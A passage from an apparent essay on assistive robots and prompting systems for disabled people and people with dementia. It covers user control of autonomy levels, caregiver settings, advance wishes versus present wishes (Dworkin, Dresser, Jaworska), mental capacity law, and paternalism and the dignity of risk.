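Participants had no clear preference for more autonomy, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so it doesn't show that they were indifferent. They found the low-autonomy version more work than a fully automatic one they had used earlier, but automating a single choice didn't seem to reduce the effort. On average, they said they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and making errors bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time.

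The six people with the most limited movement gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy than the other four, and found the robot more useful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people who can move more expect more of a robot. A designer who tested only people with more movement might underestimate how much those with less would value it.

The low-autonomy version had two advantages in this experiment. The arm still moved itself, whereas one participant estimated that steering a robotic arm by hand would take him 45 minutes for one bite. The researchers had also made sure that any choice the user made would work, though people at home would sometimes choose badly.

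Participants' comments don't fit on one scale from less autonomy to more. One man wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except its speed. Another preferred the robot to act by itself and ask him how to proceed only if it failed.

In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025), Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues describe a later version they built that allows this kind of switching. By default, its app waits for the user before each stage of a bite, but users can let it continue automatically. They can pause the arm whenever it is moving, choose what it should do next or steer it themselves.

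Five people with motor impairments and a man who had helped design the robot first used it to eat a meal on a university campus. The typical bite took between one and nearly two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Most participants still felt more independent and more in control than when a caregiver fed them.

The man who had helped with the design, a 43-year-old with quadriplegia, then ate ten meals with the robot at home over five days. In six meals, the robot brought at least 80% of bites to his mouth by itself, and in five it picked up at least 80% by itself. At other times, the lighting interfered with its face detection, or a damaged camera mount made the fork land off-centre and the food roll away.

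He dealt with many of these failures by taking over part of the work. Sometimes he let the robot move the fork above the food, then paused it and steered the rest of the way. When he didn't trust it to find his face, he steered the fork to his mouth. Steering it there took many separate movements, so he changed the arm's resting position until one press of a button was enough. He said he would have been frustrated if he had been unable to stop the robot from repeating a failed attempt.

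This is good evidence that switching levels during a task can rescue it. But he co-wrote the paper and knew the robot well, and researchers were there to set it up and monitor its software. He could also see what had gone wrong, remember what he had tried and invent a way around it. Even he didn't want to control everything. He replied "Totally automate that" when the researchers discussed letting him adjust how the robot represented obstacles around him.

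### Wheelchairs that take over

Powered wheelchairs are a better test of whether people with cognitive impairments want this kind of control. Care homes often refuse them to residents with dementia because of the risk of collisions. Some experimental chairs reduce the risk by stopping before they hit something. In early tests, cognitively impaired drivers found the stopping frustrating and wanted more control over where they went.

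Researchers in British Columbia tested three modes of powered wheelchair assistance with ten residents of three care homes. The residents were 62 to 98 years old and had mild to moderate cognitive impairment, and five had already been refused a powered wheelchair. In the basic safety mode, the chair slowed near an obstacle and stopped about 30 centimetres away. In the steering mode, it turned away from obstacles while the resident kept driving. In the automatic mode, it did all the driving, but the resident could stop it. A researcher simulated all three modes with a second joystick, so the results don't depend on how well current software can drive.

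Each resident used all three modes for five tasks, such as parking under a table and driving along a hallway, and ranked the modes after each task. This gave 50 comparisons for each pair of modes.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering or basic safety | 28 | 9 | 13 |
| Steering or automatic | 26 | 17 | 7 |
| Automatic or basic safety | 26 | 18 | 6 |

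Residents preferred the steering mode overall, by a statistically significant margin over each of the other modes. The chair intervened more in this mode than in basic safety mode, but residents could keep moving. One man complained that the basic mode "stopped a lot" and left him to find a way around the obstacle by trial and error. People may therefore feel more in control of a system that does more, if it helps them get where they are going.

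Preferences also seemed to vary with the task, though the differences within each task were not statistically significant. Residents tended to favour the automatic mode in the hallway. They liked it least under the table, where the chair brought their knees and hands close to the edge, and some shouted or waved to make it stop.

The automatic mode had other drawbacks. One woman often fell asleep in it and feared she would forget how to drive. Another insisted that the chair should go where she wanted "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it hurt nobody. The researchers told the chair's operator the destination in every trial, so the trials did not test the harder problem of guessing it. Even so, one man objected when the chair's directions conflicted with the way he wanted to go.

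These residents could say what they wanted, although some of their answers were unclear or contradictory. But the researchers chose the mode for each trial, so the study can't show whether residents would remember that other modes existed or be able to switch modes when they needed to.

### Why a setting isn't enough

The case for letting users set the level is that they know their own preferences and can act on them without having to persuade a designer. A setting works well for the man with the feeding robot, but less well for people who don't change it, whose needs change quickly, or who can't operate the controls.

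The default level applies to everyone who never changes it. Some of these people may be satisfied, but others may not know the setting exists or may be afraid of breaking something, and the designer can't tell which from the setting alone. In the Essex flat and with the feeding robots, researchers explained the options and helped people try them, so neither project measured how many people would find and change a setting on their own. Designers therefore need to justify the default by what would happen if nobody changed it. Waiting for the user is a sensible default when a robot is moving a fork toward someone's face, but a poor one when someone has forgotten a pan on the stove.

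Needs can also change faster than people adjust a setting. One man in the wheelchair study, who had Parkinson's disease, wanted the chair to drive him to the dining room when his symptoms made movement difficult and wanted to drive himself at other times. He could explain this clearly, but on a bad morning, someone with dementia may not remember how to ask for more help.

Suppose a woman can wash her hands alone on seven mornings in ten and needs prompts on the other three. She goes without help on those three mornings if the prompts are always off, and gets prompts she doesn't need on the other seven if they are always on. If she turns them on herself but remembers on only one of the three mornings when she needs them, she still goes without help on two.

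The system could instead judge each morning whether she needs prompts. If it is right 80% of the time on both good and bad mornings, she goes without needed help on an average of 0.6 mornings in ten and gets unneeded prompts on 1.4. She goes without help less often than when she turns the prompts on herself, but she gets some unneeded prompts, and another inference about her replaces her own choice. She may also be confused when the system speaks on some days and not others. As a compromise, she could set limits, such as "never speak while I have visitors", and the system could adjust itself within them.

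### Caregivers who choose the settings

When the user can't manage the settings, a caregiver usually has to. Hwang and Hoey's *Smart Home, The Next Generation* reports what six people caring for someone with dementia wanted from COACH after seeing prototypes of a control screen. They wanted to choose where the cameras and speakers went, which activities COACH helped with, and the wording and timing of its prompts. They also wanted alerts when COACH could no longer help, a way to check on the person remotely, and reports that might reveal a decline in the person's abilities.

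Caregivers know things that a designer does not. A daughter may know that her father always dries his hands slowly, or that he responds better to his nickname. But the six caregivers had never lived with such a system, so they may have misjudged which controls they would use.

The caregivers also wanted to put COACH on standby when the person was having a "bad day", so that they could help directly. The man with Parkinson's, by contrast, wanted his wheelchair to do more on bad days. A system that automatically increased its help whenever someone's performance dropped would suit him but might get in the caregivers' way.

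Managing the settings is also work, and the caregivers worried that they would trade some of the burden of care for the burden of running a complicated system. Hwang and Hoey cite a 2005 review reporting that people abandon about 90% of assistive devices for cognitive disabilities after brief use, for reasons such as a lack of caregiver support. The man with the feeding robot expected his caregivers to offer to feed him themselves if setting up the robot took too long, and he thought that would be reasonable.

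A harder problem is that caregivers have their own interests. Hwang and Hoey note that more independence may be good for a person but conflict with a caregiver's worries about safety. A very sensitive stove guard reassures a son who lies awake worrying about the hob, but his mother's dinners go cold when it shuts the hob off unnecessarily. A tired husband might set COACH to prompt sooner so that handwashing takes less time, even though his wife would often have started by herself if it had waited.

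The conflict doesn't always lead to more automation. Hwang and Hoey give the example of a daughter who doesn't want a smart home to help with cooking because she enjoys it and it makes her feel like a good daughter. If the system could have helped her mother to cook, the daughter's choice preserves a role she values but leaves her mother less independent. But the mother may enjoy being cooked for, and a designer can't tell from the system's setting whether it serves the mother or the daughter.

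Settings can also let one person monitor another. One participant in the Essex trial thought an agent that learned the household's habits would be a good way to "keep an eye on" how much television the children watched. The remote link and activity reports that dementia caregivers wanted could be used in a similar way, and the person with dementia may not know about them.

Designers can limit these conflicts without excluding caregivers, whether or not the caregivers have legal authority to decide for the user. They can give the user a simple pause control that caregivers can't disable, except where pausing would be dangerous. They can make a caregiver's temporary changes expire, so that prompts sped up on a rushed morning return to their usual pace the next day. They can also show caregivers the effects of a change. For example, a husband might see that his wife started alone on six mornings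 last week when COACH waited 20 seconds before prompting her, but on only one when it waited five.

Hwang and Hoey propose that people start building their own smart home when they first notice mild memory problems, with relatives joining in. At that stage, users can still say which tasks they want to keep doing themselves and which kinds of prompt they find insulting. They also have time to get used to the system, and their relatives can learn how it works before caregiving takes up too much of their time. Hwang and Hoey hadn't tested the proposal over the years that dementia takes to progress. The settings would need regular review, because a prompt that a user found insulting early on might later be the only one they understand.

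## Whose wishes count when the user has dementia

A person's wishes early in an illness can conflict with what they want later. Suppose a woman with mild dementia tells her daughter that she never wants a machine telling her how to wash. Five years later she needs help at the sink, and her daughter installs a system that gives spoken prompts and sends video to the daughter's phone. The woman has forgotten what she said. She likes the voice and usually follows the prompts.

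Her past wish, formed when she could still think the decision through, was to have no machine. Her present wish is to keep the voice. Her hypothetical wish is what she would want if she understood the situation. If she knew about the camera, and that a care worker would otherwise have to help her wash, she might keep the prompts but stop the video.

The hypothetical wish is the hardest to establish because it depends on which of her values we imagine her having. She might prefer the care worker given the values she had five years ago, or the voice given her present tastes, and she can't confirm either guess.

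### Dworkin's argument for earlier wishes

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in a seemingly random order, and Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. In the 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that, before her illness, Margo had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. *Eudaimonia and well-being* (Byers, 2020) explains that Dworkin thought doctors should follow the document even though Margo was happy and had no wish to die.

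Dworkin had set out the argument from autonomy earlier, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986). He asks why anyone should respect a choice that is bad for the person making it. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. Dworkin rejects this because we also let people act against what they believe to be their own interests, as when someone smokes but wishes they didn't, or refuses treatment so that someone else can have it. His own answer is that autonomy lets people shape their whole lives according to their own values.

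On this view, people with serious dementia can no longer shape their lives in this way, so autonomy gives no reason to respect their present choices when those choices are bad for them. But a decision they made earlier about their future care was part of shaping their lives, so it still has authority. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy.

Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. Dworkin thinks that if the man begs for blood while in his right mind, doctors should give it to him, because he has changed his decision. But if an accident has left him temporarily deranged when he begs, Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate his autonomy. He wants the blood just as much in both cases, but only in the first can he revise his earlier decision, an ability Margo has permanently lost.

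A second argument concerns what is good for Margo. Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal, from critical interests, which are interests in having what one values come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, by Agnieszka Jaworska, illustrates critical interests with a sailor who wants his wooden boat to survive him. Preserving the boat after his death still makes sense as something done for his sake. On this view, treating Margo would give her more pleasant days but frustrate a more important interest in how her life as a whole goes.

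Dworkin admits that the conclusion is severe. Carers may be unable to refuse a person who pleads to live. Dworkin allows that they may have good reasons to give in, but he does not accept that doing so would respect the person's autonomy. He also assumes that someone with severe dementia is still the same person who made the earlier decision, and he accepts that many of these conclusions fail if that assumption is wrong.

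### Dresser's and Jaworska's replies

In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser (2018) doubts that people know enough to make such decisions, citing research showing that they often overestimate how much an illness or injury will reduce their well-being. Many people with dementia adapt to a life they would once have dreaded. This is a strong objection to an advance directive based on fear of being miserable, but a weaker one when the person expects to be happy with dementia and still doesn't want her life to end that way.

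Dresser also argues that carers can affect only the person's present and future, so they should consider what that person can still care about. In *Diet, Changing Desires, and Dementia*, Davies recounts Dresser's example of a patient who once valued physical pain for religious or philosophical reasons. She now has dementia, has forgotten those reasons, and is in pain and frightened. Refusing her pain relief for the sake of her old beliefs would be cruel. Dworkin can reply that people's critical interests survive even if they forget them, as the sailor's do after his death. But the example is good evidence that earlier values shouldn't always take priority. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) likewise concludes only that carers should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life.

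Another objection is that the Jehovah's Witness's case may not support following Margo's document. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respecting autonomy requires honouring only desires that the person still has. The Witness's convictions may persist while he is deranged, since they will guide him again when he recovers, but Margo's convictions will not return.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska disputes Dworkin's view of what dementia takes away. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to have values with the ability to act on them in a complicated world. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may have lost only the second. She may still believe that helping others is good but be too confused to work out how to help. Jaworska thinks that a person who can still value things keeps her authority over how others treat her,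 and that other people should help her act on her values. An assistive device could provide some of this help.

In later work, Jaworska lowered the requirement from valuing to caring, which needs a lasting emotional attachment but no judgement about what is good. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, shows that this has an odd result, because an old wish can stop counting and then count again when the person's other cares change. Ms Bell, who has dementia, happily gives away heirlooms that she once wanted to keep in the family. On Jaworska's view, her old wish doesn't count at 85, because she still cares about pleasing people, but it counts again at 88 if she can no longer care about anything.

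Franklin-Hall proposes asking, for each value separately, whether the person still understands it. If Ms Bell understands why the heirlooms mattered to her and no longer agrees, she has changed her mind, and her old wish no longer counts. If she can't understand it any more, she hasn't truly revised the value, and it still counts for something alongside what she cares about now. This approach avoids giving all the authority to either her past or her present wishes, but a carer has to judge what she still understands and then weigh the old value against the new one.

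### A vegetarian who reaches for meat

Oscar, a Swedish vegan activist with Alzheimer's disease, lived in a home that served him vegan meals at his wife's request. *Shifting identities* (2025), Vegetarian for Life's summary of a panel discussion, reports that staff gave him meatballs by mistake. He liked them and noticed for the first time that other residents had different food. From then on he refused vegetables. His wife said that the disease had distorted him and that he would want to stay vegan. According to Vegetarian for Life's *Exploring ethical dilemmas in dementia* (2024), an ethics committee decided that he should have meat.

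Dresser's position supports the committee. Jaworska's probably does too, provided Oscar could still value or care about something. Dworkin's position is less clear. Precedent autonomy requires an actual decision about the person's present circumstances, and Dworkin states that former habits are not enough. Years of vegan meals don't show what Oscar had decided about a future in which he forgot his reasons and wanted meat. But his critical interest in a life that harmed no animals might still count against letting him have the meatballs.

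An explicit request would strengthen the case for vegan food. The Alzheimer's Society's *Making sure your diet and choices are respected as you get older* describes how a man called John found his father eating ham sandwiches in hospital. His father had been vegetarian for over 30 years but had forgotten. John's mother, also a vegetarian, then asked John never to let her eat meat, and later developed dementia herself. Unlike his father, who had only a habit of not eating meat, she had made a decision about exactly this situation. Andrea Lavazza, who wrote about Oscar's case with Massimo Reichlin, told the panel that a written request like hers would probably have changed the outcome for Oscar.

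A vegetarian with dementia who reaches for meat may not want meat. Vegetarian for Life's *Loss of capacity and requests for meat* points out that vegetarians often say "sausage" at home when they mean a vegetarian one, and that dementia can make foods harder to recognise. The charity campaigns for vegetarians in care, so it has a reason to favour this explanation, but carers can easily test it by offering a meat substitute that looks the same. If the person enjoys it, nobody has to choose between their past and present wishes.

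Davies adds that keeping someone on a vegetarian diet usually harms them much less than refusing them pain relief. But if a person will eat only food they used to reject, as Oscar's refusal of vegetables suggests, the harm becomes serious.

### Capacity for a particular decision

Before anyone weighs these wishes, they should check whether the person can make the decision now. Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Jenny Henderson, a member of the same panel who has assessed capacity for a Scottish tribunal, remarked that someone who couldn't run the Bank of England can still choose what to eat. Pope (2023) notes in lecture slides on US practice that a person may have capacity in the morning but not in the afternoon. He adds that someone who can't make complex decisions may still be able to choose a person to make decisions for them.

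Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, people lack capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. A woman who will have forgotten the conversation by lunchtime may still be able to decide at ten o'clock whether she wants a device that speaks to her in the bathroom.

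The Act has five principles. Others must assume that an adult has capacity unless they establish otherwise, and must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before concluding that they can't. An unwise decision doesn't by itself prove incapacity. Anyone who acts for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would achieve the same purpose. The Act was still in force in September 2026, when *Capacity, the ‘support principle’ and assisted dying* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) discussed how an assisted dying bill would incorporate the Act's duty to help people decide.

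Dworkin uses a broader test, the overall ability to live by a coherent set of values, and explicitly rejects judging this ability task by task. Someone could therefore fail his test and still have the legal capacity to choose her dinner.

No prompting system described so far can assess capacity. COACH's estimate of awareness is no substitute, because a woman who can't remember the next step in washing may still be able to say that she doesn't want to wash. A low MMSE score isn't enough to determine capacity either, because the test doesn't measure the ability to make a particular decision.

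### Deciding for someone or helping them decide

The table shows how three standards would apply to a vegetarian with dementia who reaches for a ham sandwich.

| Standard | Question | Who decides | At the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted judgment | What would she choose if she still had capacity? | Someone else | Probably a vegetarian meal |
| Best interests | What would be best for her? | Someone else | It depends on her beliefs, pleasure, distress and health |
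| Supported decision-making | What help does she need to choose? | She does | Show her both sandwiches, explain that one is ham, and let her pick |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the usual legal view puts a person's written instructions first, then substituted judgment, and best interests only if nobody knows enough about the person's values. This order suits someone who is permanently unconscious, because they have no present wishes that could conflict with their past ones. It is much harder to defend for someone like Margo, who has present interests.

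The general standard in the Mental Capacity Act is best interests, but it includes much of substituted judgment. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, any relevant statement they wrote while they had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced them. The Act doesn't rank past wishes above present ones, so it doesn't settle what Oscar should eat.

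Medical treatment is different because an advance decision to refuse a specified treatment binds doctors if it is valid and applies to the situation. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must also be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. English law could therefore require doctors to follow a document like Margo's. However, an advance decision isn't valid if the person has since done anything clearly inconsistent with it, so people could dispute whether Margo's evident enjoyment of life counts.

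In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave present feelings more weight in cases of confinement. The case concerned a proposal to let people who lack capacity consent to confinement through their wishes and feelings (Hall, 2026, *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*). Seven judges overruled the court's 2014 *Cheshire West* decision, under which a person without capacity could count as deprived of liberty even if they were content. Under the new ruling, someone who lacks capacity to decide about their home and care can still give "subjective consent" to arrangements that would otherwise deprive them of liberty (39 Essex Chambers, 2026).

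Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Contentment can be weak evidence of consent, because a person may see no alternative to the arrangement. The ruling is about confinement, and it doesn't mean that a resident who smiles at a prompting device has decided to have one.

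### The dispute over Article 12

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities challenges the practice of deciding for others. It gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else and requires states to give them the support they need to use it. Legal capacity here means having rights and being able to exercise them, whereas the Mental Capacity Act tests the mental ability to make a decision. Article 12 also requires safeguards that respect the person's "rights, will and preferences", and it doesn't mention best interests.

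In its first General Comment, in 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that Article 12 requires states to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. It also concluded that denying people legal capacity because of a test of mental ability is discriminatory. The committee said that if nobody can establish what a person wants even after significant efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not on their best interests. In 2017, it told the UK to abolish substitute decision-making.

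Some governments still disagree with this reading of Article 12. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, both declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances, with safeguards. The UK ratified it in 2009, but Parliament hasn't made it part of domestic law, so the Mental Capacity Act still governs decisions in England and Wales.

The committee's main argument is that tests of mental ability treat people unequally. People without disabilities may make choices that others consider foolish, while these tests expose mainly disabled people to being overruled. Deciding for someone can also become a habit that leaves no reason to improve the support. The main counterargument is that some people in late dementia can't form or express a view, however good the support. Whoever interprets their will is then making the decision, and calling this support could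 hide how much power that person has.

The two sides disagree less in such cases than their language suggests, because both accept that someone else may have to act. They differ most when a person's wishes are clear but others think them harmful. The committee's standard gives others much less room to overrule those wishes, which is an issue in the debate about paternalism. The standard also does not settle Oscar's case, because his will and preferences could include both his veganism and his liking for meatballs.

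### What a system learns from past behaviour

A system that learns from behaviour can favour past or present wishes even if nobody chose between them. Suppose a kitchen assistant has recorded a woman choosing vegetarian dinners on 300 evenings, and she then chooses ham on the next ten. If the assistant counts every evening equally, it will estimate a 97% chance that she wants a vegetarian dinner tomorrow. If each new evening makes up 10% of the updated estimate, the estimate falls from 100% to about 35% over those ten evenings. If the assistant uses only the last ten evenings, the estimate is zero.

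Checking which of these methods best predicts her dinners doesn't show which wish should count, or whether she has changed her mind, forgotten her beliefs or mistaken the ham for something else. A designer should treat a sudden break with a long habit as a reason to involve someone who knows her, instead of letting the system gradually adjust its estimate until its suggestions change.

Behaviour also depends on what other people offer. Before the mistake with the meatballs, Oscar's meal records would have shown that he ate vegan food every day. They would have been poor evidence of his present wishes, because his wife had chosen the menu and he didn't know there was anything else.

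Dworkin gives earlier wishes the most authority, but his theory gives little support to a system that simply continues old habits. Precedent autonomy doesn't allow others to construct the life that seems most consistent with a person's past. A record of habits is useful evidence for substituted judgment, but it isn't an instruction from the person.

### Instructions given in advance

People could give a device instructions while they still have capacity. These would be most useful on matters they can already understand, such as who may see the video or whose voice the prompts should use. Under the Mental Capacity Act, such instructions wouldn't normally be binding, because binding advance decisions cover only the refusal of treatment. But carers would have to consider a written statement when working out the person's best interests.

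Good instructions also cover what to do if the person later wants something different. Vegetarian for Life suggests asking carers to consider meat substitutes if the person appears to want meat. This protects the person's earlier commitment without ignoring their new appetite. Similarly, the woman at the sink could have said that she would rather have a machine's prompts than a stranger's help if she had to choose. Her statement ruled out machines but didn't mention the alternative, so it is a poor guide to what she would have chosen.

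A person could also say whether they want reminders of their old commitments. Vegetarian for Life describes Mrs F, a 75-year-old with Alzheimer's disease who changed her mind about things that had once been extremely important to her. Her husband reminded her of what she used to want, but her carers did not. A reminder can help someone act on a value she still holds, the kind of help Jaworska has in mind. If the reminder means nothing to her, repeating it at every meal only pressures her. A device could give the reminder once and leave any further discussion to people who can see how she reacts.

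An advance instruction can't settle everything. People are bad at predicting how they will feel, as Dresser argues, and someone writing in 2026 can't foresee what a device will be able to do in 2036. An instruction such as "keep prompting me even if I object" deserves particular caution, because following it would mean ignoring the person's later objections.

### When the person keeps objecting

One refusal may reflect a bad morning or a misunderstood prompt. If a woman tells her prompting system to be quiet day after day, she probably objects to the system itself. It should then stop prompting and alert a carer, unless stopping would be dangerous. The carer can find out whether she dislikes the voice, the timing or the whole idea. To detect repeated refusals, the system has to record them separately from failures to respond, which COACH doesn't do.

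For everyday help, all three thinkers give reasons to take a user's continuing objections seriously. Dresser would count the woman's distress directly, and Jaworska would add that her objection may express something she still values. Even Dworkin accepts that opposing people with dementia can agitate them so much that it does more harm than good. The woman's earlier agreement to the system doesn't outweigh these reasons, because she expected it to help her, and if it upsets her every day, it isn't doing what she agreed to.

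The reverse case, in which someone once objected and is now content, is harder. Franklin-Hall describes Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and lives in a care home. He walks around half-dressed and has little privacy in his room. He doesn't seem to mind, but his children know that he used to consider privacy essential to a dignified life. He probably wouldn't mind a prompting system with a camera in his bathroom either. On Franklin-Hall's view, his old wish for privacy may still count because he can no longer understand and reconsider it. Respecting it would also take nothing away from him, because he would still get his prompts if the device processed the images itself, deleted them at once and sent no video to staff.

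## Paternalism and the dignity of risk

A woman with dementia may be able to decide whether to cook, even if her choice frightens her family. If they stop her for her own good, they are acting paternalistically. Whether that is wrong depends on how much she understands, how dangerous her cooking is and what else they could have tried.

### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, Gerald Dworkin (a different philosopher from Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about Margo) gives a definition with three conditions. Someone acts paternalistically towards another person if they:

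1. interfere with that person's liberty or autonomy,
2. do so without that person's consent, and
3. do so only because they believe it will promote that person's welfare, interests or values.

A device has no beliefs, so any paternalism comes from whoever installed it or chose its settings. A son who fits a stove guard because he worries about his mother acts paternalistically if he does it without her agreement, even if she never objected. Fitting the same guard to protect her neighbours isn't paternalistic.

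A prompt is not paternalistic if the user asked for it, or if it helps them with something they are trying to do and they can ignore it. Telling someone who wants to wash her hands where the soap is leaves her as free as before. Gerald Dworkin makes the same point about warning labels on cigarettes. Sunstein and Thaler use the word "paternalism" more broadly. They call reminders, warnings and default settings "nudges", and describe nudging as libertarian paternalism because it steers people towards their own goals without removing any options. Dworkin replies that "benevolence" would describe this just as well.

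A prompt can still be paternalistic. A recorded voice that falsely tells the woman a nurse is waiting for her to wash interferes with her autonomy by giving her a false reason to act. A prompt that keeps repeating after she has refused arguably interferes with it too, because she can stop it only by giving in.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is soft if the person's choice isn't voluntary and informed, and hard if it is. The standard example, from John Stuart Mill, is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. This is soft paternalism, whereas stopping him after he has heard the warning and decided to cross anyway is hard paternalism.

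The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. Misinformation, compulsion, excitement, alcohol and impaired reasoning make a choice less voluntary. A man who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs, thinking it is salt, hasn't chosen to eat arsenic. Feinberg would let the state stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or while the state finds out whether it is. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, explains that Feinberg later set a higher standard of voluntariness for choices that risk harm that is more serious or harder to reverse. A woman with dementia might therefore understand enough to choose a salty dinner but not enough to choose to keep a gas cooker.

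Impairment alone is not a reason to interfere. Feinberg sees no reason to stop a drunk or mentally ill person from walking home along a safe road. He was writing about laws, but relatives and care staff can apply the same standard and interfere only when there is evidence of danger as well as doubt about the person's understanding.

The table shows how these ideas apply to a woman who sometimes leaves pans on the hob. In each example, her family chose the device for her own good without asking her.

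| Device | Does it limit what she can do? | Is it paternalism? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to check the pan | No, she can ignore it | No, unless it deceives her or continues after she refuses |
| Reminder or warning that the hob is on | No, it gives her information | No, if the information is true |
| Timer set to 30 minutes by default | Only if she can't change it | Yes, if she can't find or work the setting |
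| Automatic shut-off | Yes, until she restarts the hob | Soft if she has forgotten the pan, hard if she knows the danger and wants to continue |
| Lock on the cooker | Yes | Soft if she doesn't understand the danger, hard if she does |

A shut-off that she can reverse resembles pulling the man back from the bridge, because it interrupts her and then lets her continue. But restarting the device shows only that she can press a button, while the man shows that he has understood a warning. If she can't work the button, the interruption becomes a permanent ban, even though nobody has checked what she understands.

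### The argument for protecting people

The argument for overriding a person's choice usually has four premises:

1. Without the intervention, the person is likely to suffer serious harm.
2. The person can't appreciate the danger.
3. The intervention would prevent the harm.
4. Nothing less restrictive would prevent it.

Suppose a man often lights his gas cooker and forgets it, and has twice set fire to a tea towel. He can't follow his daughter's explanation of the danger and denies there was ever a fire. Notes and an alarm haven't helped, so she fits a valve that cuts off the gas when he leaves the kitchen. All four premises are plausible here. Leaving him alone wouldn't respect any decision of his, because he never decided to risk a fire. A fatal fire would also end his freedom to make the choices he still understands. The valve takes little from him, since he can still cook as long as he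 stays in the room.

The argument for overriding people to protect them is often weaker in real cases, partly because others overestimate the danger, as healthcare professionals do with fires. In *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained*, guidance on dementia for the UK Department of Health, Manthorpe and Moriarty (2010) note that social and cultural perceptions influence judgements about risk more than probabilities do. The argument also leaves out what the person gains from taking the risk. Feinberg thinks a reasonable decision takes account of how likely and how serious the harm is, how likely the person is to achieve their goal, how much the goal matters to them, and whether they could achieve it more safely. Outsiders find it hardest to judge how much the goal matters. Manthorpe and Moriarty point out that being unable to make a cup of tea can affect a person's well-being and sense of who they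 are.

A risky choice also doesn't prove by itself that the person fails to understand the risk. Feinberg allows others to presume a lack of understanding when a choice is bizarre, such as chopping off one's own hand, but they must then investigate and let the person go ahead if the choice turns out to be voluntary. He doesn't think the presumption applies to smoking, because many rational people knowingly accept its risks. Cooking with a poor memory is more like smoking than like self-mutilation, so the family needs evidence about what this person understands. A diagnosis of dementia isn't enough, because capacity depends on the particular decision.

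The intervention may not work either, as the Australian trial of fall-prevention alarms suggests. Even an effective device may be more restrictive than necessary. Manthorpe and Moriarty suggest asking whether changes to the cooker would let someone cook independently, or whether a support worker could go with them to a football match. Families and care homes may reject such options because they take time or money, but that doesn't show the options wouldn't work. When the danger is immediate, it makes sense to restrict first and try the alternatives later, provided someone sets a date for trying them.

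If the person does appreciate the danger, the argument depends on hard paternalism. Feinberg rejects hard paternalism in criminal law, however large the harm and however slight the coercion. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains that he regarded people's sovereignty over their own lives as all or nothing. Arneson replies that some interferences restrict people far more than others. A law requiring seat belts barely affects how someone lives, whereas a law imposing a religion affects almost everything they do. He thinks an absolute ban on paternalism is fanatical when the interference is trivial and the benefit enormous.

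Arneson's reply is persuasive for a stove guard that requires a competent cook to press a button once a month, but much less so for disconnecting the cooker of someone who has cooked every day for 50 years. Small interferences can also add up. A woman might reasonably accept a stove guard, a door sensor, a locked medicine cabinet and a bathroom camera one at a time, but find that together they leave her with few decisions of her own.

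### Robert Perske's argument

Perske (1972), in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, whose title uses the ordinary term of the time, argued that denying people normal risks damages their dignity, holds back their development and lowers them in the eyes of others. Robert Perske, who ran an association for children with intellectual disabilities in Omaha, Nebraska, wrote that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety".

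Perske had toured services in Sweden and Denmark. In Stockholm, he found clubs whose members included both students and young people with intellectual disabilities. Those with disabilities had to learn to reach the clubroom in the city centre alone before they could become full members. Leaders sometimes took a group to an unfamiliar district and expected everyone to find their own way home. On a trip to an amusement park, the leaders might arrange to be "called away". Elsewhere in Sweden, people moved out of institutions into flats, sometimes without supervision.

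The workshops he visited were more dangerous. A 19-year-old with Down's syndrome operated a punch press that stood at least ten feet high and could have crushed his hand. In another workshop, 15 deaf workers operated heavy lathes. Because they couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, their foreman taught them to watch for it.

Perske wanted people to have a "fair and prudent share" of risk, suited to their abilities and judged by what other people normally accept. The machines, for example, carried the usual risks of industry in those countries. He objected when local governments required an outside fire escape and special wiring for a small group of people with disabilities, but not for a family of the same size in the same house.

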